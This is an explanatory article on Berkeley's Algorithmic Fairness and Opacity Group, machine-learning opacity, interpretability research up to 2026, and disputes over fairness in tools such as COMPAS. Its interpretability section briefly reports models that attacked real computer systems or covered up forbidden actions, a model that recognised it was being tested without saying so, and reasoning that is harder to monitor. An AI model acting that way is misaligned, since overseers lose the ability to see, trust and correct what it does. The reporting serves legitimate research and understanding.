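# The Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group (AFOG) at UC Berkeley

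## What is AFOG, and what has it done?

The Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Group (AFOG) is an interdisciplinary research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its members study how automated decision systems can treat people unfairly and why such systems are hard to understand. The group belongs to the School of Information, where professors Jenna Burrell, a sociologist, and Deirdre Mulligan, a legal scholar, co-directed it. It began meeting regularly in the 2017–18 academic year, with a research gift from Google.

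An algorithm is a set of steps that turns an input into a result. For example, it might turn a loan applicant's income and debts into a yes or a no. In older software, a person wrote those steps. A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories using rules it derived from examples, such as the records of many past loans. Opacity means that the people who live with a system's decisions, or even its makers, cannot tell how it reached a result. AFOG's members usually study a program as part of a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. For the loan classifier, that includes the bank officer who can override it and the law on what the bank must tell an applicant it turns down.

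Both problems had drawn public attention by 2017. *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018) cites academic articles, newspaper stories and a White House report from the preceding years on software in criminal justice, online advertising, consumer credit and image recognition. (Daniel Kluttz was a postdoctoral researcher who helped run the group.) Two cases in the report show how unfairness and opacity go together. Kyle Behm, a young man, repeatedly lost job opportunities because of a questionnaire that employers had borrowed from mental-health screening. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, lost a large part of her health benefits when a new algorithm began allocating them. Neither could see how the decisions were made, and neither process had a built-in appeal. People in that position can hardly argue that a decision was unfair, because they cannot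 find out what it was based on.

Computer scientists had already responded by writing mathematical definitions of fairness and building classifiers to satisfy them. AFOG's founders thought this work was valuable but too narrow. Burrell had published an article on opacity in machine learning in 2016. She and Mulligan brought together Berkeley faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students to challenge the technical framing as well as add to it. The group met biweekly in its first year. In 2018 documents, it called itself the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity *Working* Group. The longer name remained in some use, and both names refer to the same group.

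### The workshop of June 2018

AFOG held its first summer workshop, "Algorithms are Opaque and Unfair: Now What?", on 15 June 2018 in South Hall on the Berkeley campus. Each of the four panels took up a question from the year's meetings, and the group published a report on each panel on 13 August. The reports are position papers meant to extend the discussion as well as record it, so a reader often cannot tell which panellist held which view. They report no experiments of their own.

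The opening panel discussed what a technical "fix" for fairness can and can't accomplish. The panellists agreed that software should aim at fair results, but rejected the idea that any single mathematical definition could secure them. Part of the problem is the data. Burrell and colleagues use a scheme from other researchers that separates the raw data, the thing the data supposedly measure, and the final decision. Bias can enter at any of the three. For example, a program meant to predict crime is trained on arrests, which are a poor stand-in for crime. Social scientists routinely worry about such gaps. The panellists thought that machine-learning practitioners rarely did, and that they focused on checking a model's errors on test data, which cannot reveal that the data measure the wrong thing.

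One panellist discussed unfairness beyond the software, using the example of cash bail, the American practice of keeping defendants in jail before trial unless they can put up money. Judges who set bail increasingly consult risk assessment tools, software that scores how likely a defendant is to be re-arrested or to miss a court date. The panellist argued that the unfairness came much more from what cash bail does to poor and minority defendants than from how accurate the scores were. Even if the score is accurate, a poor defendant still lacks the money. On this view, bail reform requires a change in policy, and a "fair" algorithm does little to fix an unfair system. That seems right about cash bail, but the scores still matter, because a court that gives up cash bail may well rely on them more.

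The panel therefore recommends that researchers study how engineers build these systems, since nearly all published work judged them from outside. Practitioners should document what their data measure and how well. Both groups should learn the history of the field they are entering, including its reform movements, before deciding that the field needs a classifier.

The second panel took as its title a common reply to criticism of this kind, that automated decisions are imperfect but human ones are worse. It found the comparison badly posed, partly because people and machines make different mistakes. An image classifier may tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a mistake no person would make, but it has none of a tired official's prejudice. It is also limited to a fixed list of inputs, which may number in the tens of thousands, whereas a person can consider a new fact when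 the case seems to call for it. And people are still involved in automated decisions, because somebody has to configure the software and decide what to do with its output.

The example was Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service. The customer chooses how high a confidence score must be before the software reports two faces as a match. In a 2018 test at the default setting of 80 per cent, Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, about 5 per cent of the total, with people in a database of arrestees. African-American and Latino members made up a disproportionate share of the false matches. Amazon recommended a threshold of 99 per cent or more for many police uses, on page 131 of a 433-page manual, but on Amazon's own blog an analyst from a county sheriff's office told police to use 85 per cent. One blog post is weak evidence of what police departments do in general, but it is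 enough to show that nobody can say whether the software is fairer than a detective until someone has chosen the threshold, and that the person choosing may never have seen Amazon's recommendation.

Another objection to automated judgement is that reducing a person to a set of data wrongs them, even if the result is correct. Better software could not meet this objection. Burrell and colleagues trace Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation to this idea of dignity. The article restricts decisions made by machine alone where they have legal or similarly serious effects. American law has no equivalent rule.

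The authors therefore recommend studying how to combine humans and machines instead of pitting them against each other. They suggest borrowing from research on ships and aircraft, where memory and judgement are spread across a crew and its instruments. They want to know what professionals do when they disagree with the software, which one of the panellists, the sociologist Angèle Christin, had studied in courts and newsrooms. They also ask for measures other than overall accuracy, such as whether a lender's errors fall more on women than on men.

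Burrell alone wrote the report on the third panel, about the autonomy of people subject to automated decisions. She points out that if fairness is only a matter of choosing the right definition, engineers and managers do all the work and everyone else waits for the result. The obvious model for involving everyone else is the "flag", the button that website users press to report offensive content. It takes a second to use, and a company can count and sort the responses. But it offers a fixed list of complaints, users usually get a decision with no explanation, and site policy can remain unchanged. Burrell suspects that it puts users to work more than it empowers them. It is also poorly suited to reporting unfairness, because one person's case seldom reveals a pattern. For example, employees know their own salaries but not their colleagues', which is one reason unequal pay for women has been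 so hard to fight.

Another difficulty is that many of the people affected by a program never use it. A better button on a judge's screen, for example, does nothing for a defendant with a risk score. For such cases Burrell recommends an appeal to a human being, especially where people cannot opt out or go elsewhere. She cites Indiana's automated welfare enrolment, which gave applicants no way to trigger human review, so people with a legal right to benefits had no reasonable means of claiming them. She contrasts this with Wikipedia, where volunteers run programs that automate more than 3,000 tasks. Anyone can write to a program's owner, and an owner who does not answer can lose the account and have the program shut down.

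Burrell acknowledges that although Wikipedia is open, participating fully takes hours a week and a long apprenticeship. She also proposes that designers consider leaving out data about things people cannot control, but concedes that this can make a classifier less accurate while other data still serve as proxies for the same information. She also suggests paying outsiders to find unfairness, as software companies pay hackers to find security holes, so that the work of complaining does not fall on the people the system already treats worst.

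The last panel asked whether anyone can audit an algorithm. In his part of the report by Burrell and colleagues, Andrew Smart explains that an audit is an independent check that a process followed agreed rules. Checking the results alone is not enough, because a badly controlled process can produce good results by luck. Smart's most useful example is medical devices. American law requires their makers to record every stage of design, from the first requirements to later changes, in a "design history file" that government inspectors can read. The level of control required depends on the device's intended use, which is all that distinguishes a tongue depressor from a popsicle stick. By the same reasoning, an algorithm could be low-risk when used to recommend films but high-risk when used to look for tumours.

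Smart and the panellists acknowledged that the analogy has limits. Unlike a plane crash, unfairness can go unnoticed for years. Auditors also need a standard, and there are many valid definitions of fairness. The designers of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, audited it and passed it, while journalists using other measures found it unfair. Even in financial auditing, the most mature kind, most of the firms that suddenly failed in the crash of 2008 had just received clean audits. Smart's recommendations are therefore modest: companies should keep records at each stage of development so that an audit is possible, researchers should design audits that examine working practices as well as code, and auditors should write reports that people outside their profession can follow.

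### Google's part

Google's Trust and Safety division gave AFOG its research gift and co-sponsored the workshop with the School of Information. Burrell and colleagues acknowledge the support in each panel report but do not state the amount. Two of the workshop's five organisers, Allison Woodruff and Jen Gennai, were also from Google. Four of the fourteen panellists were Google employees, one on each panel. Woodruff moderated the panel on auditing and commented on drafts of all four reports, and Gennai commented on three. The report does not list an employer for Smart.

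A company that pays for research into the harms of its own products may get gentler research, even if nobody censors anything. Scholars who hope for another gift can choose other subjects, and discussions that include the company's staff may settle on remedies the company finds acceptable.

But researchers also need access to companies. Outsiders can test what a system does, but the people who decide how it works are inside firms. Burrell and colleagues say there is too little research on engineers mainly because companies keep researchers out, and they urge those companies to let them in. AFOG had some access because it met regularly with Google's staff. That access seems to have been to people and not to records, since the four reports draw on published research, press coverage and the day's discussion, with no internal company data.

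The reports give some support to either side. They discuss two of Google's failures, the episode in late 2016 when a search for "Did the Holocaust happen?" returned a Holocaust-denying page near the top of the results, and the image-labelling program that captioned a photograph of two African-Americans as "gorillas". Burrell asks whether design teams could answer to users rather than shareholders, and tells companies to reconsider how much they really need to conceal. On the other hand, the most detailed criticism of any product concerns one of Amazon's. Smart notes that American and European drug regulators can close a company that keeps failing its audits, yet none of his six recommendations calls for such a regulator. A sceptic would start with his introduction to them, which suggests that voluntary audits could make overly restrictive legislation less likely. But an independent scholar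 might have written the same, and none of this is evidence that Google influenced the text.

Work connected to the group also had funders other than Google. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019), an article on how different disciplines understand the word "fairness", had support from the National Science Foundation, the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology and a gift from Microsoft. Its authors thank AFOG's members, and Gennai by name, for discussions of fairness.

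### Teaching, talks and campus ties

In 2020 AFOG won a grant from the Public Interest Technology University Network to train students. According to New America's *Grantee Spotlight* (2021), the purpose was to build a route into careers in algorithmic fairness research. AFOG partnered with two other Berkeley programmes, Cal NERDS (New Experiences for Research and Diversity in Science) and the D-Lab, which trains students in data science. The three teams argued that science degrees leave little room for social questions, although women and students from marginalised communities often care about them intensely. They also argued that graduate students in law or social work who are interested in technology face pressure to stay in their own discipline.

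The programme combined coding workshops with public lectures and days spent shadowing professionals. In January 2021, 120 students registered for a bootcamp. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman opened the lecture series by questioning whether bigger social networks are better, and the partners announced the activist Tawana Petty as the next speaker, for 14 April 2021. AFOG was also recruiting a postdoctoral researcher at the time. New America quotes some happy participants, but it was too early to know whether any of them would make a career in the field.

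The latest dated event with AFOG's name on it is a 10 October 2022 panel on David Robinson's book about an algorithm and the people who shaped it. According to Chartable's *Voices in the Code*, Mulligan and Iason Gabriel of DeepMind discussed the book with Robinson, and AFOG sponsored the event with the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

AFOG's closest ties on campus are to those two centres, largely through Mulligan. The Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Deirdre K. Mulligan* lists her as a faculty director of the first and an affiliate of the second, as well as a faculty adviser to the cybersecurity centre's AI Policy Hub and to the CITRIS Policy Lab. Her posts do not make AFOG a branch of any of the centres.

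### Later careers and present status

Both directors left Berkeley for a time, and one, Burrell, seems to have left for good. Data & Society, a New York research institute, announced in *Announcing Our Next Director of Research; Search for 2022-24 Role* (2021) that she would become its director of research in August 2021 for one year, on leave from her professorship. The institute's later, undated profile, *Jenna Burrell*, describes both the professorship and the research directorship in the past tense, which suggests that she did not return as planned. It lists her as an affiliate of the institute and a visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo.

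Mulligan also went on leave from Berkeley, in her case to join the government. *Deirdre Mulligan Named OSTP Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Policy* (Cooper, 2023) reported her appointment in March 2023 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. By 2024, when the computing society ACM published an interview with her, she was principal deputy US chief technology officer. She also directed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office before returning to her chair.

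Kluttz moved to industry. Credo AI's *Daniel Kluttz*, a profile written for a 2024 conference, lists him as a senior director in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, where he led the programme that reviews the company's most sensitive uses of AI. Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist who sat on the second panel and helped write up the first, was a postdoctoral researcher at the School of Information in 2018. He later became an assistant professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, whose staff page, *Joshua A. Kroll*, gives no starting date.

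It is unclear whether AFOG is still active in 2026. Its members were still reading colleagues' drafts until about 2022, since *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) thanks them for comments. After the October 2022 panel, the only evidence is in biographical notes, which conflict. Burrell's profile refers to AFOG in the past tense. Two profiles of Mulligan from after her White House service, the Knight First Amendment Institute's and Data & Society's *Deirdre Mulligan*, call her a co-organiser of the group in the present tense, but people often copy such lines from older biographies without checking them. Other Berkeley groups work on similar questions, and at least one existed alongside AFOG, since the 2022 paper thanks both. There is no evidence that any of them is its successor.

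## Why can machine-learning systems be hard to understand?

The fullest account of opacity by anyone in AFOG is Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, which predates the group. It is about classifiers used for tasks such as filtering email, flagging suspicious card payments and rating people's credit. Burrell argued that these programs can be opaque for three different reasons, and that a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

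Burrell's article is good evidence of what one founder brought to AFOG, but much weaker evidence of what the members agreed on. Burrell went on to co-direct the group, "opacity" is in its name, and the title of its first workshop began "Algorithms are Opaque". But the article came out more than a year before the group's regular meetings began, Burrell thanks a different Berkeley seminar in the acknowledgements, and Mulligan did not co-write it.

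### Secrecy, skill and mismatch

One reason for opacity is deliberate secrecy. A company may hide how its classifier works to stop competitors from copying it or to avoid awkward questions. It may also have a better motive, such as preventing spammers from learning exactly how a filter scores messages and writing ones that get through. The obvious remedy is disclosure, but where publishing the code would do harm, an independent auditor can inspect it confidentially.

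Another reason is lack of technical skill. Most people cannot read code, so they learn little when it is published. The remedy here is education, both for the general public and for people such as journalists who investigate on the public's behalf.

Burrell spends the most time on the last reason, a mismatch between mathematical optimisation and human reasoning. To train a classifier, a computer adjusts a large set of numbers until the program makes few mistakes on the examples. The numbers don't have to correspond to ideas a person would use, so even a skilled programmer with all the code and data may be unable to explain a particular result in terms that make sense to people. Burrell thinks scale makes this worse, because a classifier small enough to follow is seldom accurate enough to be useful. Her suggestions include simplifying the models and keeping machine learning out of some critical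 decisions.

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to reject a loan applicant, and a court orders the bank to publish its code. The applicant can't read the code unless she learns to program, and even then she may find only thousands of numbers with no evident meaning. A simpler model, such as a short points system, would help with that, but not if the bank kept it secret.

### A network that reads digits

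Burrell applied the idea of mismatch to two classifiers small enough to inspect completely. One is a neural network, a program loosely inspired by brain cells, that identifies handwritten digits. The network receives each digit as 64 numbers, one for each pixel in an 8×8 grid. These go to 25 "hidden" nodes, so called because they sit between the input and the output. Each hidden node multiplies every pixel's number by a weight, adds up the products and passes on a signal that depends on the total. A final layer combines the 25 signals into a score for each possible digit, and the network picks the digit with the highest score. The step from pixels to hidden nodes alone involves 64 × 25 = 1,600 weights.

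Burrell found that none of the network's 25 hidden nodes matched a recognisable stroke, such as a loop or a horizontal bar. A person explaining how to recognise an 8, by contrast, would probably mention two loops, one on top of the other. When Burrell trained the network again on the same data, it ended up with different weights. Training starts from random numbers and improves them step by step, and many different sets of weights can work about equally well.

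The changing weights are weaker evidence than the missing strokes, because two networks could have different weights and still rely on the same patterns, with a node in one detecting what a different node detects in the other. But the missing strokes show only that Burrell could not find a pattern by looking, and better tools might find one.

### A filter that adds up words

The other classifier is a spam filter with a vocabulary of 1,899 words. Training gave each word a weight, positive if it counts towards spam and negative if it counts against. "Our" has a weight of 0.500810 and "click" has a weight of 0.464474. "Nigeria", which many people associate with a notorious kind of email fraud, has a weight of −0.001861, so it makes a message look very slightly more legitimate.

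To score a message, the filter adds up the weights of the words in it. Take an invented message, "Click our Nigeria page", and suppose that "page" is not in the vocabulary:

0.464474 + 0.500810 − 0.001861 = 0.963423

This illustration leaves out the constant term, a fixed number that the filter adds to every message's total before deciding, so it is not enough to determine the verdict. But nearly all the score comes from two ordinary words. Word order makes no difference, so "page Nigeria our click" would score the same.

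Burrell then gave the filter a real scam email, which it classed as spam. After she took out "please" and the mention of money, the filter classed it as legitimate. People usually recognize a scam by its story, in which a stranger has an unlikely reason for getting in touch and wants something. Removing "please" does not change that story. The example shows how differently the filter and a reader sort messages, though one email is little evidence of how easy it is to fool spam filters in general.

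I think this filter is only partly opaque. Anyone can read the list of weights and do the addition, and a scammer can see from the list exactly which words to avoid. The filter gives a complete account of each verdict, which the digit network does not, but it doesn't give a justification. If someone asks why their email went to the spam folder, "because it contained the word 'our'" is true, but most people wouldn't accept it as a reason.

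### Is opacity a choice?

Joshua Kroll, a panellist at AFOG's 2018 workshop, argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that calling a computer system inscrutable is a category error. Somebody built the system for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use, and others can ask for that person's reasons.

On this view, people can understand a system without following its inner workings by studying its design or its behaviour. Studying the design includes asking who set the requirements and which alternatives they rejected. Studying the behaviour means comparing the system's inputs with its outputs and their effects on people. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. The correlation may be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a competent review would reject the model. To those who blame complexity, he replies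 that aircraft are complex too, and their engineers still give robust guarantees of safety. A company that applies machine learning to a pile of data without asking what the result should capture has chosen not to understand its own system, which Kroll calls malpractice.

He also argues that the changing weights are just a result of poor practice, because engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that needs randomness. That is true, but reproducing the same 1,600 weights would not make them easier to interpret.

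Kroll concedes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally hard to understand, but he denies that understanding them is what matters. He is probably right for a regulator deciding whether a bank may use a classifier. But a loan applicant wants to know whether the system was right about her, and good test results show only that it is usually right. Tests also catch only the failures that somebody thought to test for. The image classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies would pass any test in which all the wolves stood in snow.

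### Simpler models and human minds

If it does matter how a model works, developers could use models that people can follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a well-known case for this in 2019. Her examples included a short list of rules, based on a defendant's age, sex and past offences, that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as the commercial tool COMPAS. She argued that models for records of this kind often don't need to be complex to be accurate. She also warned that an explanation added to a complex model afterwards may describe it inaccurately.

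Using a simple model helps most when there are few inputs and each one already means something to people, as in a table of ages and offences. Much of what people want computers to handle does not come in that form. Nobody has a short list of rules for reading handwriting that works as well as a neural network, for example. Burrell's spam filter is mathematically simple, but a person still can't look at its 1,899 weights and find an understandable reason for its decisions.

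Another objection is that machines are opaque, but so are people. In *Fear the Black Box*, Berjon describes a version he thinks is overconfident: AI is no more of a black box than human intelligence, and since we trust human intelligence, we need not fear AI. The premise is hard to deny. Kroll also observes that we do not understand how humans make decisions, and a loan officer may well make up reasons after the fact.

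But people can trust a loan officer without knowing how the officer thinks, because an applicant can ask questions, point out anything unusual about her case and complain to a manager. The officer also has a rough idea of what the applicant would consider a fair reason. A classifier repeats the same quirk at every branch, whereas quirks vary from one loan officer to another. These points support a right to contest decisions more than a right to have them explained.

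### What researchers can see inside models in 2026

Burrell's network had 25 hidden nodes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can have trillions of adjustable numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside these models and disagree about how much of it people can understand.

For years the evidence seemed to support Burrell. Many individual neurons, the counterparts of her hidden nodes, appeared to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated ideas into the same neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and other researchers misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a story in *MIT Technology Review*, he now thinks the cat-and-car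 neuron responds to a V shape that both share.

Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original image network. When he trained versions with later design improvements, at least 99 per cent of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He also made a preliminary estimate that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of what he calls "neuron poles" had one main function and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. If he is right, Burrell's failure to find strokes may be due more to her small network and the tools of the time than to the nature of neural networks in general.

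*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Another critic, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Goodfire published more systematic measurements in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy which passages would activate the neuron, when the alternative was random text. This is much better evidence than a hunch, although Cammarata is a co-author and the descriptions work best for a neuron's strongest responses. Knowing what each part responds to also does not explain why the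 parts together produced a particular answer.

A plausible description can also be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

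*Circuits Updates* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a subtler version of the problem. Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two patterns of internal activity that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other did nothing, because it had to do with the numerical codes that programmers use for colours. The researchers then gave another model the usual descriptions of several similar patterns and asked which one affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446, barely better than guessing. Information about what each pattern connects to improved the score to 0.355. These figures are rough because the test used only ten groups of patterns.

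Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to put the numbers inside a language model into words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from that description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have carried much of the information. The researchers found cases where the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that it was in a test, but its output did not mention this. Because the training rewards good reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful description, they checked such findings by other means.

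These tools matter more now because the reasoning that language models write out before they answer is becoming less useful for addressing Burrell's problem. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

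Lindsey's update, published on 3 December, also explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its old goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not think these tools are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The mismatch that Burrell described is therefore smaller than it was in 2016, but it remains. Researchers can often say what a part of a model responds to, but they still cannot reliably explain whichever decision someone asks about.

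Lindsey also gives a reason to doubt Kroll's hope that design records and test results are always enough. Some models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic's researchers have had to look inside the models to find out why. Kroll could reply that a company should not release a system until it understands the system well enough to rule out such behaviour, but Kroll would then be conceding that the inner workings matter.

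### From opacity to power

By 2021 Burrell was writing less about how classifiers work and more about who controls them. That July she and the sociologist Marion Fourcade published *The Society of Algorithms*, a review of research on how algorithms are changing social institutions. The Platform Economies Research Network introduced Burrell as AFOG's co-director when it streamed a conversation with her and Fourcade in September, but the review was their own work, not a statement by the group.

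Burrell and Fourcade describe a "coding elite" whose power comes from technical control of digital systems. The "cybertariat" below it consists of the marginalised or unpaid workers whose labour those systems use. They also argue that mathematical optimisation has spread through education, medicine, credit and criminal justice, so institutions increasingly treat people according to statistical predictions about them. This can change who gets ahead in life, and some of the people affected have resisted.

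Burrell had already touched on power when she wrote about deliberate secrecy, which is one way of using it. But in 2016 she traced the mismatch to mathematics and scale, which are nobody's fault in particular. The later essay makes that mismatch seem less central. Even if engineers made the loan classifier perfectly clear, the bank would still decide what counts as a good borrower, and the applicant would have no say.

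Kroll had already argued that opacity comes from the unequal relationship between those who control a system and those it affects. He mainly proposed better engineering, with careful requirements, testing and records. Burrell and Fourcade give a reason to doubt that this would be enough, because the engineers would belong to the coding elite.

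## Why do people disagree about whether an algorithm is fair?

Suppose the loan applicant finds out how the bank's classifier works and complains that it is unfair. A lawyer, a computer scientist and a sociologist could look into her complaint honestly and reach different conclusions, because "fair" means something different in each field. Mulligan, Kroll and their Berkeley colleagues Nitin Kohli and Richmond Wong make this argument in *This Thing Called Fairness*.

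The article is closely connected to AFOG but is not a statement of the group's views. Three of its four authors had worked for two years in an interdisciplinary effort at the university on fairness and opacity in algorithmic systems. The article doesn't name the effort, but the description fits AFOG, and a footnote lists the group (with "Opacity" and "Fairness" swapped in its name) as an example of interdisciplinary work. The article also describes meetings on the subject where its authors saw people confuse each other by using the same words differently. Those meetings probably included AFOG's discussions.

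### One word in four fields

American law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or religion. For example, a lender may not reject someone for being unmarried, even if marital status predicts repayment. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule harms a protected group more than others, and that the business has no real need for the rule or could meet the need in a less harmful way. Judging borrowers by ZIP code can harm some ethnic groups more than others because they are concentrated in particular areas. Lawyers also call a procedure fair if it lets people see the evidence against them, correct it and be heard, whatever the result.

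Lawyers disagree among themselves too, for example about whether equality before the law allows remedies for past racism or requires colour-blindness. The US Supreme Court let a law school consider race in admissions in 2003, over Justice Clarence Thomas's objection, and largely adopted his view in 2023.

Philosophers ask what would justify a rule or a way of sharing things out. John Rawls thought a fair society was one that people would choose without knowing their own place in it. Luck egalitarians think people's prospects should depend on their choices and not on chance. Utilitarians think the right action is the one with the best total consequences. Mulligan and colleagues write that for a utilitarian this action must also be the fairest, since any other would leave someone with less. This part of their article is less convincing, because the action with the best total can also leave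 someone with less, which is a standard objection to utilitarianism.

Social scientists tend to look at how people came to have unequal chances. Many see race as something that societies create and maintain, so they doubt that an engineer can remove it by deleting a column of data. Racism has already affected the arrests, addresses and incomes in the other columns.

Computer scientists usually want a definition of fairness that a program can satisfy. One such definition, individual fairness, requires the program to treat similar people similarly, which is useful only if someone can say which people are similar. Another, group fairness, requires some statistic to be equal across groups. Its simplest version, demographic parity, requires the program to accept the same share of each group.

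Mulligan and colleagues show how a program could pass this test and still be unfair. Suppose a model evaluates men's applications and accepts 80 per cent of them. For each woman, the program picks a random number from 1 to 10 and rejects her if the number is 9 or 10. It accepts about 80 per cent of women too, but it ignores their applications, so a woman's qualifications don't affect her chance of being accepted.

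Banning random numbers would not solve the problem. An advertiser could show an advert to equal shares of white and minority users, but choose white users who want the product and minority users who can't afford it.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Other statistical tests measure a program's mistakes, and these were central to the argument over COMPAS, the risk assessment tool. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the tool's scores in Broward County, Florida. According to Mulligan and colleagues, ProPublica found a large racial difference in the false-positive rate, which is the share of people flagged as likely to do the predicted thing among those who do not do it. Among defendants whom the police did not re-arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants.

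Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because a given score meant the same risk of re-arrest for black and white defendants. One way to check this claim is to compare the share of people flagged as high-risk in each group who are later re-arrested, which is called the positive predictive value.

Both sides could be right about the numbers. For example, the tool might assess two groups of 1,000 defendants, with re-arrest rates of 50 per cent in group A and 25 per cent in group B. In each group, it could flag 60 per cent of the people the police later re-arrest, and 60 per cent of its flags could be correct.

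| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later re-arrests | 500 | 250 |
| Correct flags (60% of re-arrests) | 300 | 150 |
| All flags (60% of them correct) | 500 | 250 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| People with no re-arrest | 500 | 750 |
| False-positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 100 ÷ 750 = 13.3% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be re-arrested in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But people who are not re-arrested are three times as likely to have been flagged in group A as in group B, which is the kind of gap ProPublica objected to.

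The gap follows from the arithmetic. Let *p* be a group's re-arrest rate, *t* the share of future re-arrests that the tool catches, and *v* the positive predictive value. Then:

False-positive rate = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups, only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs, and it is 1 for group A and one third for group B. The gap disappears only if the re-arrest rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

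Mulligan and colleagues call the two sides' demands mathematically incompatible, which is slightly too strong for this simplified example. A court could meet both demands by letting *t* differ between the groups. If the tool flagged only 167 people in group A, about 100 of them correctly, the false-positive rate there would fall to 13.3 per cent and the predictive value would stay at 60 per cent. But the tool would flag only 20 per cent of the people in group A who are later re-arrested, compared with 60 per cent in group B. An imperfect tool cannot make all three rates equal when re-arrest rates differ, so somebody has to decide which inequality to accept.

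The re-arrest rates are open to dispute. Police in Broward County arrested black people at nearly twice the rate of white people, and some of that difference may reflect where police patrol and whom they stop. Northpointe's claim is therefore only about the risk of arrest.

### Questions in place of a definition

Mulligan and colleagues offer a fairness analytic, a set of six dimensions for stating what someone means by "fair". They do not say which side was right. They modelled the analytic on a similar tool for discussing privacy that Mulligan had helped to create. Each dimension comes with questions, which the table below puts in simpler words.

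| Dimension | Questions |
|---|---|
| Theory | What is fairness for? Why should this be fair? What is the opposite of fair here? What is a good example of fairness? |
| Relationship to society | How is fairness related to justice? Whose point of view are we taking? What does the system include? |
| Unfairness | What would violate fairness? Who would be responsible? What harm would follow? |
| Protection | What should fairness provide, and for whom? Which characteristics and groups are we comparing, and how finely? |
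| Provision | Who has to behave fairly? Does fairness come through law, design, education or something else? Who puts it into practice? |
| Context | In what setting does fairness apply? Is it a universal rule or a case-by-case judgement? When do we measure it, and can it change? |

The two sides in the COMPAS dispute could probably agree on a purpose, such as treating every defendant with respect, but they disagreed about what fairness should provide. Courts and Northpointe wanted the tool to rate risk the same way for everyone, while ProPublica wanted its error rates to be equal for both races. A defendant might care more about whether her own score is right and how to correct it if it is wrong. Some critics object to judging anyone by statistics about other people, and equal error rates would not satisfy them.

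The most useful question may be what the system includes. ProPublica and Northpointe both argued about the scores, but one could also ask whether judges' decisions are fair, or whether the right people end up in jail. Automatically releasing people with low scores creates a different danger from locking up people with high scores without a proper hearing. A wider view also brings in other remedies. For instance, text messages reminding defendants of their court dates might help both the defendants and the courts, without anyone having to choose between definitions of fairness.

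Mulligan and colleagues also cite the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. They take it to mean that risk assessments should err towards release. This is a reason to flag fewer people, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because a court could reduce the rate of wrong flags in both groups and still leave it much higher in one than in the other.

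The analytic is meant partly to create political visibility, which means that people can see the value choices built into a system and debate them as political choices. For example, if engineers have to say whom the cut-off for a "high-risk" score protects and whom it disadvantages, they will find it harder to present the cut-off as a technical setting.

### What courts do with the scores

Risk scores affect defendants mainly through the people who use them. Angèle Christin, one of AFOG's 2018 panellists, studied how people use algorithms by observing and interviewing them at work. Her article *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares criminal justice with web journalism. Stanford News (2017) reported that in both fields she found a gap between how people were meant to use algorithms and how they actually used them.

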